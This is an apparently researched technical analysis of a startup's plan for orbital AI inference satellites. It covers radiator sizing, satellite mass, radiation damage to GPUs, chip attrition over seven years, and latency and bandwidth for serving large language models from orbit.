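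A real panel also absorbs heat from its surroundings. Forethought's model uses a white paint that emits infrared well (emissivity 0.92) but absorbs only 9 percent of sunlight. At 20°C, a panel with this paint emits 770 watts per square meter and absorbs 137, for a net loss of 633. At 40°C, the net loss is 866. Shedding 100 kilowatts therefore takes 158 square meters of panel at 20°C, or 115 at 40°C.

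The model seems to have two errors that partly cancel. It applies the 9 percent figure to the Earth's infrared glow as well as to sunlight, but a surface absorbs infrared about as well as it emits it. Correcting this reduces the heat the panel sheds by roughly 50 watts per square meter. The model also has the Sun shining squarely on one face, which adds 123 watts of absorbed heat per square meter, and a satellite could avoid most of that by keeping the panel edge-on to the Sun. In a dawn-dusk orbit, an edge-on panel would have to turn one face toward either the Earth, which would warm it, or the direction of flight, which would increase drag. The panel's paint also darkens in orbit, and if it came to absorb twice as much, the panel at 20°C would shed only about 500 watts per square meter in Forethought's model.

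Turyshev's base case leads to a similar size. He calculates 2,500 square meters of radiating surface for a satellite that delivers one megawatt to its computers, or 250 for 100 kilowatts. If both faces of each panel have a clear view of space, that is about 125 square meters of panel. An estimate of 100 to 160 square meters of panel, around half a tennis court, therefore seems reasonable for Orbital.

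### Why cooling is not free

Poon is partly right that "cooling is free", because a satellite uses no water and radiating the heat takes no electricity except to run the pumps. But Orbital has to build, launch and unfold the radiator, and a satellite that loses its radiator can no longer compute.

The cost of shedding this heat depends mainly on the radiator's weight. The space station's radiators shed only about 13 watts per kilogram, according to Forethought, and at that rate Orbital would need 7.7 metric tons of radiators for a single satellite. They also take up a lot of area. The station's main system has six radiators, each about 23 by 3.4 meters, which together can reject 70 kilowatts, or about 150 watts per square meter.

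The space station's radiators are a poor guide to what Orbital could achieve. The station keeps the ammonia leaving its radiators at about −40°C, and Forethought calculates that a panel at 20 to 40°C emits 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat from the same area. The station's designers also worked in the 1990s and had little reason to save every kilogram. Forethought expects carbon-fiber radiators to shed 175 watts per kilogram in its cautious case and 360 in its better ones, including the plumbing. A radiator for 100 kilowatts would then weigh about 570 kilograms in the cautious case and 280 in the better ones.

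Forethought's argument is convincing on area, which follows from well-tested physics, but less so on weight. It puts the panels and plumbing at 2.4 to 3.6 kilograms per square meter, near the light end of the 2 to 10 kilograms that Turyshev gives for radiators with their structure and puncture protection. At 10 kilograms per square meter, a 158-square-meter radiator would weigh 1.6 tons. The best hardware evidence is from ground tests of carbon-composite radiators built by NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Forethought infers about 90 watts per kilogram from those tests, roughly half its cautious figure. At that rate, Orbital's radiator would weigh 1.1 tons.

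Forethought estimates that the radiator accounts for only 2 to 4.5 percent of the total cost of an orbital data center, less than operators on the ground spend on cooling. But cooling is still expensive for Orbital, because even a radiator of 280 to 570 kilograms would cost about $2 million to $4 million to launch at SpaceX's current price for shared launches.

### Two tons and 100 meters

*Стартап Orbital предложил запустить до 100 000 дата-центровых спутников* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the application to the FCC gives each satellite a dry mass (without propellant) of 1.5 to 2.5 tons. It also describes the 100 meters as the combined span of the solar arrays and radiators, which probably explains why Brown applied the figure to the whole satellite and Oladimeji applied it to the radiators.

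The 100-meter span is plausible, because good cells and a radiator need about 400 square meters, which would make a strip that long and 4 meters wide. With silicon cells sized for seven years, the strip would be nearly 9 meters wide. The space station is slightly longer, at 109 meters, but weighs about 420 tons, around 200 times as much as one of Orbital's satellites. A satellite this long and light bends and sways easily when it turns or fires its thrusters, which can upset the aim of its laser links. Poon lists "precision control of very large structures" among the things Orbital needs from Reflex. Drag is less of a concern, at least for the array, because in a dawn-dusk orbit a panel that faces the Sun flies edge-on through the thin air.

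The satellite's mass of 1.5 to 2.5 tons is harder to believe. At 100 kilowatts, that works out to 40 to 67 watts per kilogram. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing for a complete satellite, or only 17 to 29 watts per kilogram. By his figures, Orbital's satellite would weigh 3.4 to 5.9 tons, and the array, battery and radiator alone would weigh about 2.9 tons. He uses 100 kilowatts as a reference size for his calculations, not as a design that anyone has qualified for flight.

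The Condor-Ultra, a commercial satellite platform that the California manufacturer Muon Space wants to launch from 2028, is another reason for caution. isstracker.pl's *Muon Space unveils Starship-class satellite platform for orbital data centers* reports that it will initially have 20 kilowatts of power and weigh three times as much as an earlier 500-kilogram model, or about 13 watts per kilogram. Muon is building the platform for many kinds of customers, so it has less reason to sacrifice everything else for power, but it is also an established satellite maker designing specifically for the orbital data center market.

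A rough weight budget for the satellite shows where Orbital would have to make it lighter. The estimate for the computers is based on a ground rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, which weighs about 1.4 tons and draws around 130 kilowatts. According to GeekRadar, Nvidia is trying to cut the weight of its next rack to a third for use in orbit. The light version of the budget assumes that Orbital gets the same reduction.

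| Part of a 100-kilowatt satellite | Light version | Heavier version |
|---|---|---|
| **Solar array** | 610 kg (165 W per kg, the top of Turyshev's range) | 1,970 kg (Starlink V3 type, sized for seven years) |
| **Radiator and plumbing** | 280 kg (thin panels at 40°C) | 570 kg (thicker panels at 20°C) |
| **Battery** | 25 kg (chips off during eclipses) | 470 kg (chips at full power) |
| **Computers** | 350 kg (a third of a ground rack's weight) | 1,050 kg (same weight as on the ground) |
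| **Total** | 1,265 kg | 4,060 kg |

The frame, thrusters, steering, laser links and radiation shielding add more weight. In a 2.5-ton satellite, the light version leaves more than 1.2 tons for them, which might be enough. In a 1.5-ton satellite it leaves 235 kilograms, which seems too little for a spacecraft 100 meters across. The upper end of Orbital's range is therefore possible if the satellite uses expensive solar cells and a radiator that nobody has flown, and nearly everything goes well. Darth Sahara notes that the figures may still change as the design is finalized, and the weight will most likely go up.

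### A 250-kilowatt Orbital-1

The power figure has already changed. In July, Darth Sahara wrote that Orbital-1, the satellite planned for 2028, should come as close as possible to the 100-kilowatt design. On September 10, Reflex announced a development agreement with Orbital and gave Orbital-1's planned peak power as "approaching 250 kilowatts".

The 100-kilowatt and 250-kilowatt figures may describe the same satellite. Chips that use 100 kilowatts need 116 to 125 kilowatts from the array. To still supply that much after seven years, silicon cells would have to start out producing about 210 to 225 kilowatts. With a little extra for recharging the battery, the array's peak output would be close to 250 kilowatts.

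But Reflex also writes of rejecting "hundreds of kilowatts of heat continuously", more than a satellite with 100 kilowatts of computing would produce. Orbital may have made the satellite bigger. The company has described each satellite as a single rack, and the new target may be a full rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs, which draws up to about 230 kilowatts.

In that case, Orbital-1 would need about 680 square meters of the best cells and 230 to 300 square meters of radiator. It would need more radiator to shed the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. The satellite would weigh about 4 to 6 tons at the weight-to-power ratio in the FCC application, or 8.5 to 15 tons at Turyshev's ratio. Working with Reflex gives Orbital the experienced spacecraft team it needed. But Reflex says the arrays would be far larger than those on any commercial satellite flying today, and the two companies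 have until 2028 to build them.

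## Processors, radiation and hardware that cannot be repaired

Whatever its size, Orbital-1 will depend on chips that Nvidia originally designed for data centers staffed by technicians. In orbit, the chips have to withstand years of radiation, and nobody can replace the ones that fail.

### The chips Orbital has named

Orbital says Pathfinder will carry a Blackwell GPU, but that description doesn't specify which kind. Nvidia uses the Blackwell design in products ranging from Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that draws up to about 130 watts, to data-center GPUs that draw 1,000 watts or more. A small GPU would be much easier to power and cool on a partner's satellite, but testing it would reveal less about the hardware Orbital wants to fly later.

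Orbital has pointed to the Space-1 Vera Rubin module, which Nvidia (2026) announced on March 16, for its later satellites. The module combines a Rubin GPU with a CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and hands work to the GPU. Nvidia says the module delivers up to 25 times as much AI computing as the H100, a data-center GPU from 2022. The comparison probably mixes two number formats, in which case part of the gain comes from less precise arithmetic. Rubin's peak is about 50 petaflops (50 million billion calculations a second) with four-bit numbers, and the H100's is about 2 petaflops with eight-bit numbers.

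Nvidia's announcement gives no weight, power, price or radiation tolerance for the module, which it says will "be available at a later date". It names six companies that use Nvidia's hardware for space missions, including Starcloud but not Orbital, which was then about a month old. Mobility Engineering Technology's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* (2026) calls the module "space-qualified", but the announcement includes no test results to support that.

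### Kyber Galaxy and who can buy it

On December 1, Nvidia and SpaceX announced a much larger system, Kyber Galaxy, with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the same numbers as in Nvidia's current ground rack. According to GeekRadar, its 18 computing blades and nine switch blades plug into a central board instead of being connected by cables. Nvidia's target is a third of the ground rack's weight and volume, but this covers only the computers, not the solar arrays, radiators or communications. The first launch is planned for 2027. A technical post by Nvidia (2026) also mentions bringing the performance of a four-GPU Rubin system to orbit, which might suit a small company better.

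Other companies will probably be able to buy Kyber Galaxy, but it is unclear when. Nvidia says the project will establish a reference architecture, a standard design that its partners can build on, and mentions startups among the intended users. *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026) says the system will go into SpaceX's Starmind satellites and potentially other spacecraft. In August, *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* (Leong, 2026) reported an exclusive hardware commitment between the two companies. The headline suggests that SpaceX promised to use Nvidia's chips, which would not stop Nvidia from selling to others.

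Nvidia has not announced a price or a date for other buyers. SpaceX helped design the system and will presumably get the first units, so Orbital could have trouble getting one in time for a 2028 launch.

### How particles damage a chip

Fast protons, electrons and heavier atomic nuclei constantly pass through a satellite, and some of the damage they do to its chips builds up slowly. The particles leave charge trapped in the thin insulating layers of a chip's transistors, which changes the voltage at which the transistors switch. The chip leaks more current, starts to make errors and eventually stops working. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads. One rad is a hundredth of a joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of material.

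A single particle can also cause an immediate error by leaving a dense trail of charge, which can turn a stored 0 into a 1. Such a bit flip does no lasting damage, but if the bit helps control the processor, the whole machine may freeze until it restarts.

Latch-up is more dangerous. A particle opens an unwanted path for current through the chip, and the current keeps flowing until something cuts the power or the chip burns out. Satellite builders often protect a chip with a circuit that switches it off when its current jumps. This is harder with a large GPU because a small latch-up is easy to miss. At 1,000 watts and about one volt, the GPU normally draws around 1,000 amperes, and its demand rises and falls with the work.

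A bit flip can also cause a wrong answer without setting off any alarm, which engineers call silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million hours of simulator time that injected faults into the circuits of a production-class GPU. Some results became zero, infinity or an invalid number. When bits flipped, usually more than one flipped at once. A plausible wrong number is harder to catch than an infinity, and software tested only against single-bit errors may miss many of these errors. In a language model, many such errors would have no visible effect. Others would change a word, and because the model chooses each word based on the ones before it, the rest of the answer could change too.

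### Over the poles and the South Atlantic

Earth's magnetic field deflects many of the charged particles from the Sun and from outside the solar system. But near the poles, the field lines run almost straight down, and particles can follow them to low altitudes. A sun-synchronous satellite flies through these regions about 30 times a day. During a solar storm, the number of protons there can rise more than a thousandfold.

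Earth's magnetic field also traps protons in a belt that mostly lies above 1,000 kilometers. But the field's center is several hundred kilometers from Earth's center, so the field is weaker over Brazil and the South Atlantic, and the belt dips to about 200 kilometers there. A satellite in Orbital's planned orbits would cross this region, the South Atlantic Anomaly, several times a day. The radiation dose rises steeply between 500 and 850 kilometers because higher satellites pass through a denser part of the belt.

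Years of experience with computers on the International Space Station are therefore only partly reassuring. The station also crosses the South Atlantic Anomaly, but it flies lower, at about 400 kilometers, and stays within 52 degrees of the equator.

### Google's proton-beam test

The most useful evidence on modern AI chips comes from Google's Project Suncatcher. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Google's Trillium TPU, an AI chip that does much the same work as a GPU, in a proton beam from a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis. The protons started with an energy of 67 million electronvolts and lost some of it before reaching the chip. The beam was 8 centimeters wide, enough to cover both the processor and the memory stacks beside it. The heat sink on top would have blocked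 the beam, so the team fired it from below while the chip ran at full power.

The team ran memory tests, tests of the computing circuits and a complete AI model. It expected a satellite with shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum to receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. The memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads. In the other tests, no chip suffered permanent damage from accumulated dose, including the only one exposed to the maximum of 15,000 rads.

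At Google's rate, a satellite would receive 1,050 rads over Orbital's planned seven years, about half the 2,000 rads at which the memory faults began. That margin is comfortable at 650 kilometers, Google's example altitude. It could disappear near 850 kilometers or with thinner shielding, since a satellite that received 286 rads a year would reach 2,000 in seven years.

Temporary errors were much more common. The table converts Google's results into yearly rates at 150 rads a year. The last column assumes that a satellite with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs would respond to radiation as Google's hardware did.

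| Event | Average dose per event | Events per chip per year | Events per satellite per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Silent wrong result** | 17 rads | 8.8 | 635 |
| **Memory error that the chip detects but cannot correct** | 44 rads | 3.4 | 245 |
| **Crash of the AI chip** | 5,000 rads | 0.03 | 2 |
| **Crash caused by the CPU** | 450 rads | 0.33 | 12 |
| **Crash caused by the CPU's memory** | 400 rads | 0.38 | 14 |

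Google estimates about one silent error per three million inferences if each takes a second, and considers that rate probably acceptable. The risk is higher for longer jobs. A long answer that occupies eight chips for a minute has about a 1 in 7,500 chance of a silent error, and an AI agent that uses eight chips for an hour has about a 1 in 125 chance. A chip often serves many users at once, so an error might affect only one of them.

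The proton-beam test also only partly reproduces the effects of cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei such as iron. These nuclei deposit far more charge along their path than protons do and are more likely to cause latch-up. They are much rarer than protons, but the risk adds up across a satellite's 72 GPUs over seven years.

### What is known about GPUs

Radiation tests of GPUs go back several years but mostly cover smaller or older hardware. *Proton Testing of nVidia GTX 1050 GPU* (Wyrwas, 2017) describes a NASA test of a consumer graphics chip that nobody had tested before. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) cites NASA studies in which commercial GPUs suffered no permanent failure at doses up to 6,000 rads but sometimes needed a restart. The small Jetson Nano also kept working under moderate radiation, though *Space AI* (2025) notes a loss of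 performance.

In May 2025, Aitech, a maker of rugged electronics, used gamma rays to test its S-A2300 space computer, which includes a GPU. The journalist Oxford (2025) reports that the computer passed its checks at doses up to 10,000 rads. At the rate Aitech used, that dose takes less than four minutes to deliver, and some components degrade more when the same dose arrives slowly. The test is still good evidence about accumulated dose, but it provides almost none about errors, because gamma rays do not cause the bit flips and latch-up that single particles do.

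Radiation can cause errors that routine checks miss. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) reports both interruptions and silent wrong answers when a small image-recognition model ran on a programmable chip in a proton beam. In one case, the program kept running while the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings all looked normal. All nine failures began under a wide beam that also hit the area around the processor, including separate memory chips. None began under a narrower beam aimed at the processor. This suggests that a company like Orbital needs to test the ordinary parts around a GPU as much as the GPU itself.

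None of these tests covers a data-center Blackwell or Rubin GPU. Google's results are a reasonable first guess at how these GPUs would perform, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues warn that the long trend toward chips less sensitive to radiation ends with the 5-nanometer manufacturing generation. Rubin is a 3-nanometer chip. A large Blackwell GPU also has about six times as much memory as a Trillium chip, so it may have more memory errors.

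### Defenses and what they cost

Radiation-hardened chips are built to withstand particle radiation, and SpaceX uses some on its Starlink satellites. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for affordable AI computing because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. A hardened chip would still make sense for the small computer that monitors and restarts the GPUs.

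Ten millimeters of aluminum shielding weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, so a box around a full-size ground rack would weigh about 240 kilograms. A box around a rack with a third of the volume would weigh about 115 kilograms, nearly half of what the light version of the weight budget left for the frame, thrusters and everything else in a 1.5-ton satellite. Some of the shielding can also help with cooling. The tether-based design runs its cooling water through an aluminum housing around the electronics, which gives them a shield a few centimeters thick.

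Each added layer of shielding soon helps less than the one before. Shielding stops electrons and slow protons, which contribute much of the accumulated dose, but a proton of 67 million electronvolts can pass through about 18 millimeters of aluminum. Many protons in the South Atlantic Anomaly have more energy than that. Shielding therefore helps the chips last longer but prevents relatively few bit flips.

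Error-correcting memory handles many of the bit flips. A common version stores eight check bits with every 64 bits of data, which lets it repair one wrong bit in each group and detect two. Nvidia's data-center GPUs already have error correction, so this adds little to Orbital's costs. Error-correcting memory does not protect the circuits that do the calculations, where most of Google's silent errors arose.

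An operator can catch those errors by running each calculation twice and comparing the results, but this halves the useful output. Three runs allow a majority vote and cut the output to a third. For matrix multiplication, the main operation in an AI model, a checksum takes much less computation than a repeat run. To check the product C = A × B, the software adds up the rows of A, multiplies the resulting single row by B, and compares the answer with the sum of the rows of C. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 137 billion operations and the check about 67 million, or 0.05 percent as many. The actual overhead is higher because the chip also has to move the data for the check. Rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even when nothing has gone wrong, so the software has to allow for small differences and will miss small errors.

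At the rates in the table, a large satellite would have about one crash every two weeks, which a restart would fix. If each restart took ten minutes, the lost time would be trivial, and another satellite could rerun any short request that was interrupted. Long conversations and agent tasks are harder to recover because the chip's memory holds the work so far. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an orbital experiment in which interruptions from overheating made saving and recovering this state a major problem. Crashes from radiation would cause the same problem. Regularly copying the state to another computer would limit the loss, but the copies use storage and bandwidth.

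### Seven years without a technician

Most failures may have nothing to do with space. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models records 148 GPU faults and 72 faults in GPU memory over 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. Over a full year, this comes to:

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 percent

This is also the yearly loss that Forethought assumes. If 9 percent of the remaining GPUs fail each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after the seven years that Orbital plans is:

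0.91⁷ ≈ 0.52

A satellite that starts with 72 GPUs would have about 37 left after seven years. Over that period, it would deliver about 73 percent of the computing it could have done without failures.

This estimate may be too pessimistic. Meta counted faults that interrupted its work, and a restart probably fixed some of them. If only half the faults were permanent, about 72 percent of the GPUs would survive. Orbital could also run its chips hard for several weeks before launch and remove those that fail. But Meta's chips did not have to survive a rocket launch, radiation or thousands of cycles of heating and cooling. The estimate also leaves out shared parts such as pumps and voltage converters, whose failure could disable many GPUs at once.

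The grouping of the GPUs makes this worse, because Kyber Galaxy's layout puts four on each computing blade. With a 9 percent annual loss, each GPU has a 52 percent chance of lasting seven years. The chance that all four on a blade still work is then 0.52⁴, or about 7 percent, so only one or two of the 18 blades would be intact. On the ground, a technician would replace a damaged blade. In orbit, the software has to keep using blades with one, two or three dead GPUs, and models that need a fixed number of linked chips have to run on whichever chips still work.

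Google suggests carrying spare chips as the simplest solution. To have 72 GPUs still working after seven years, a satellite would need to start with about 139, nearly doubling the cost and weight of its computers. Letting computing capacity decline along with the solar array's output makes more sense.

### Whether an old chip is worth running

A GPU that Orbital launches in 2028 would be seven years old in 2035. By Nvidia's figures, Rubin, which came four years after the H100, does 25 times as much computing and uses roughly two and a half to three times as much power. It therefore does about eight to ten times as much computing per watt, or perhaps four to five times as much without the change in number format. After another few generations at a similar pace, Orbital's chips would perform far worse than new ones.

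Orbital can still earn money from an old chip, because electricity is free once the satellite is in orbit and revenue only has to cover the cost of operating the satellite and its communications. Newer AI models that need less computing per answer would also make old chips more useful, as long as the models fit in their memory. But software support eventually ends. In 2025, Nvidia dropped support for the V100, a data-center GPU from 2017, from its main programming toolkit.

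An old satellite would probably earn little. Suppose that each year the price of computing falls by 30 percent and 9 percent of the remaining GPUs fail. In its seventh year, the satellite would earn about 7 percent of what it earned in its first, and more than three quarters of its total income would come in the first three years. The 30 percent figure is only an illustration, and a long chip shortage could keep prices up. But if prices fall quickly, a satellite that lasts seven years would earn little more than one that lasts five, and any delay between buying the chips and launching them would lose Orbital part of the chips' highest-earning year.

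Data centers on the ground face the same falling prices, but they can replace their chips and keep the building, the cooling and the hard-won grid connection. Orbital would also have to replace the solar array and radiator, even if both still worked.

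## How a constellation would serve AI inference

Each of Orbital's satellites would answer requests from the ground for as long as its chips last. The company has ruled out training, which uses tightly linked GPUs, an architecture that Orbital wrote in April "does not translate to satellites".

In a common way of training a large model, every rack holds a full copy of the model and works through a different share of the text. After each step, all the racks have to average their corrections before any can continue. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites flying a few hundred meters apart and linked by lasers as fast as Starlink's, about 100 gigabits a second. It estimates that the satellites would train a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) hundreds or thousands of times more slowly. Its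 author, Kees van Berkel, calls the calculation crude, but the satellites would still be much slower even if it were off by a factor of ten.

Inference avoids this problem, since one satellite can answer a question without communicating with the other 99,999. Orbital could also start small, whereas a training cluster in orbit would be nearly worthless until most of it was in place. According to TechCrunch's *How an e-scooter founder raised $5 million to build space data centers* (2026), the company wants to sell inference from its first full satellite in 2028 and add revenue with each launch.

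But a single request may need many GPUs. The argument works only if they all fit on one satellite, or if satellites can share the work without slowing it down too much.

### From the ground to a GPU and back

*Startup Wants to Run AI Inference From Space* (Mok, 2026, IEEE Spectrum) describes the route a request would take. A data center on Earth receives the user's question and forwards it to a ground station, which transmits it to a satellite. Lasers carry the question from one satellite to the next until it reaches a free GPU. The GPU generates the answer, which travels back through the network to the user.

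The FCC notice on Orbital's license application suggests a slightly different route, in which Orbital's satellites would exchange data by laser with other companies' low-orbit networks and use their own radios only as a backup for tracking and control. If Orbital used Starlink, for example, the question would go up to a Starlink satellite and then travel over several laser links through Starlink's network to Orbital's satellite. This would solve a problem Mok mentions, that a ground station can reach a satellite only while it passes within range.

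Choosing a satellite for a request is harder than choosing a server on the ground. Li and colleagues point out that two satellites with the same chips may differ in battery charge, spare cooling and laser capacity. The software that assigns requests therefore needs up-to-date information on all three.

Light takes 1.7 milliseconds to travel 500 kilometers straight up and 2.8 milliseconds to travel 850. In TechRadar's *'Building gigawatt data centers in the US is becoming increasingly difficult'*, Poon says the round trip at 550 kilometers takes less than 4 milliseconds. That is correct for a satellite directly overhead, but it leaves out delays in the rest of the network. He gave SiliconANGLE a more realistic estimate of 20 to 40 milliseconds and compared it with Starlink's delay of less than 50.

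Satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit are always far from users where it is noon or midnight, whereas Starlink has satellites above most of its users at all times. In *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*, Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues (2026) calculate the light travel time through a relay network to a dawn-dusk satellite at an altitude of 650 kilometers. The round trip takes 5.4 milliseconds for a user directly below the orbit and about 80 milliseconds for a user on the equator at noon, about 10,000 kilometers away.

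By those figures, Poon's upper limit of 40 milliseconds covers the area within about 4,600 kilometers of the orbit, or roughly two thirds of the Earth's surface. Routing and queues would add to the delay. Orbital could put some satellites in other sun-synchronous orbits to get closer to users at midday, but those satellites would spend more time in the Earth's shadow.

The difference hardly matters for a chatbot. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a benchmark run by CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, 68 linked Blackwell GPUs produced 441,740 tokens a second for 16,384 simultaneous requests, or about 27 tokens a second for each. A 500-token answer would take more than 18 seconds at that speed.

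| Part of the wait | Time |
|---|---|
| **Light to a satellite 550 km overhead and back** | 3.7 milliseconds |
| **Light to and from a user below the orbit, through a relay network** | 5.4 milliseconds |
| **Poon's estimate for the round trip** | 20 to 40 milliseconds |
| **Light to and from a user 10,000 km from the orbit, through a relay network** | About 80 milliseconds |
| **The same user, with fiber to a ground station near the orbit** | About 150 milliseconds |
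| **Generating 500 tokens at 27 a second** | About 18,500 milliseconds |

The trip also delays the answer only once, before the first token arrives. The remaining tokens follow as fast as the GPUs produce them.

### Whether a large model fits on one satellite

DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), has 671 billion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up about 340 gigabytes. That would just fit in the memory of two Blackwell GPUs, but operators often spread the model across dozens.

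They do this because R1 consists largely of "experts", which are blocks of parameters, and uses only a few of them for each token. A GPU takes about as long to load an expert from memory for one token as for a hundred. Operators therefore collect tokens from thousands of users and give each GPU only a few experts to run. The tokens then have to move between GPUs at every layer, which requires very fast connections. In Nvidia's Blackwell rack, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second, about 70 times as much as one of Starlink's lasers can.

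SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* reports that a 72-GPU rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU as servers with eight linked GPUs, when each user received 125 tokens a second. A satellite with a "small cluster" of GPUs, as Orbital described it in April, could therefore waste much of its expensive solar power on chips that are mostly idle while data loads from memory, so the single high-density rack that Brown described in July makes more sense.

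A 100-kilowatt satellite is too small to run that rack at full power. Van Berkel treats it as equivalent to a 120-kilowatt rack, but only about 79 to 86 kilowatts would reach the chips. That is enough to run about 45 of the 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack at full power, or about 25 of the GPUs in a Rubin rack. Orbital could instead install more chips and run them more slowly. The 250-kilowatt version of Orbital-1 could probably power a full Rubin rack.

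Memory is less of a problem for now. Twenty-five Rubin GPUs have about 7 terabytes, and a trillion-parameter model needs about half a terabyte. A model ten times as large would need about 5 terabytes, leaving about 2 for all users' conversations. But if 9 percent of the remaining GPUs fail each year, only about 13 of the 25 will work after seven years, and the larger model will no longer fit.

Van Berkel estimates that serving a trillion-parameter model to many users takes a few racks today, and expects more efficient chips to bring this down to one satellite. According to CoreWeave, a Rubin rack running DeepSeek-R1 produces ten times as many tokens per megawatt as an older Blackwell rack at the same speed per user. But developers may use that gain to run larger models, and the leading labs keep the size of their best models secret, so Orbital would be taking a risk by fixing the size of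 its satellites years in advance. Poon told Mok that limiting each satellite to about 100 kilowatts greatly simplifies the design. According to TechCrunch, SpaceX expects up to 150 kilowatts per satellite and Starcloud expects 200.

### Splitting a model between satellites

If a model outgrows one satellite, several could share the work. Troch and colleagues examine two ways of doing this, with very different results.

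A model first processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for every token, then uses these results to generate the answer one token at a time. One satellite could process the prompt and send the stored results to another, which would generate the answer. The data crosses between them only once per request, so moving the satellites from 300 meters to 1,000 kilometers apart adds only 3.3 milliseconds. The laser link's data rate has a larger effect. At 100 gigabits a second, the transfer takes up 24 to 31 percent of the wait for the first token, compared with about 4 to 6 percent at 800 gigabits a second. This arrangement makes better use of the GPUs, but each satellite still needs its own copy of the model, so it does not help when a model is too large for one satellite.

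The other method puts the experts on a separate satellite, so data has to make a round trip at each layer for every token. For Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 94 layers, signal travel time alone would add 63 milliseconds per token if the two satellites were 100 kilometers apart. That limits each user to about 16 tokens a second, even with infinitely fast chips. At 100 tokens a second, with a tenth of the time set aside for communication, the satellites have to fly within about 1 to 3 kilometers of each other.

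Google has proposed formations with neighbors only 100 to 300 meters apart, which would be close enough. But Orbital's satellites would each span about 100 meters, so neighbors that close would have to avoid hitting or shading each other for years. Using independent satellites is supposed to make such precise positioning unnecessary.

A better option for Orbital might be to split the model between two layers and put half on each satellite. *Communication-Efficient Collaborative LLM Inference over LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) models a chain in which each satellite runs part of the model and passes its results to the next. With two satellites 1,000 kilometers apart, the signal's travel time would add about 7 milliseconds per token, which is tolerable when each token already takes 37. The GPUs could work on other users' tokens while they wait.

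Splitting a model between two satellites would use much of the laser link's capacity, however. DeepSeek-R1 passes about 14 kilobytes from one layer to the next for each token. At CoreWeave's 441,740 tokens a second, that is about 51 gigabits a second, half the capacity of a Starlink laser, and prompts would add more. Orbital could probably serve a model that needs two satellites this way, but if either satellite failed, both would be out of service until the software found a replacement.

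### Text is easy and live video is not

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 13,386 output tokens a second for each Blackwell GPU that generates answers. If all 72 GPUs in a rack did this, they would produce 964,000. This is an overestimate, because some of the GPUs have to process prompts, but it gives a useful upper limit of about a million. A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, and a byte is 8 bits:

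1,000,000 × 4 × 8 = 32 million bits per second

One satellite's text output would be 32 megabits a second, which a home internet connection can carry. If the satellite sent every token in its own message, with 250 bytes of addresses and formatting, the total would rise to 2 gigabits a second, but a Starlink laser could carry 50 times that. The bare text from 100,000 satellites would add up to 3.2 terabits a second. SpaceX describes the capacity of Starlink's laser network as "petabit" in an application quoted by the FCC, and one petabit a second is about 300 times that total.

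Even long documents need little bandwidth, because the chips take longer to process them. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026), newer Blackwell GPUs produced only 226 tokens a second each with prompts of about 128,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, and answers of 8,000. At that rate, a rack would finish about two requests a second and receive about 8 megabits of text a second. If users sent 100-megabyte scans instead of plain text, the same two requests would take 1.6 gigabits.

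Live video needs much more bandwidth than text. If 16,384 users each sent a 5-megabit-per-second video stream for a model to process, the satellite would have to receive 82 gigabits a second, nearly all that a Starlink laser can carry. Turyshev compares workloads by the data that crosses between space and ground for each kilowatt-hour of computing. For a 130-kilowatt rack, that is about 0.1 gigabytes for text and about 280 gigabytes for the live video. Generated video needs less bandwidth than live video because a GPU takes a long time to make each clip.

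Orbital could send large amounts of data straight to the ground by laser. NASA has reached 200 gigabits a second this way, according to Lux Research's *Are Orbital Data Centers the Future of AI Infrastructure?* But clouds block the beam, so a reliable service needs ground stations in many places.

### Moving conversations and models

Poon told SiliconANGLE that inference is "stateless", meaning that each request is separate from the others. This is true of the usual way to call a model, which sends the whole conversation with each new message. But operators keep the intermediate results from earlier messages to avoid processing them again. In the benchmark that Troch and colleagues use, these results for Qwen3-235B take up 3.15 gigabytes for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and 12.62 gigabytes for one of 32,000. The text of the longer conversation is only about 130 kilobytes.

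The network can keep sending a user's messages to the same satellite, but the round trip takes about 150 milliseconds when that satellite is on the far side of the Earth. If another satellite takes over, it can either process the text again or fetch the stored results, which takes one second over a 100-gigabit laser for the longer conversation.

Processing the text again looks better than sending the stored results when a satellite has to hand over all its work, for example because it switches off its chips before passing through the Earth's shadow. For 16,384 conversations of 8,000 tokens each, the stored results would take more than an hour to send over one laser, while the text would take less than a second. A full rack could then process the text in a little over a minute at the speed LMSYS measured for prompts. This comparison is rough because the storage figures are for Qwen and the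 speed is for DeepSeek. If the operator stopped assigning new requests a few minutes before each eclipse, most answers would be finished in time anyway.

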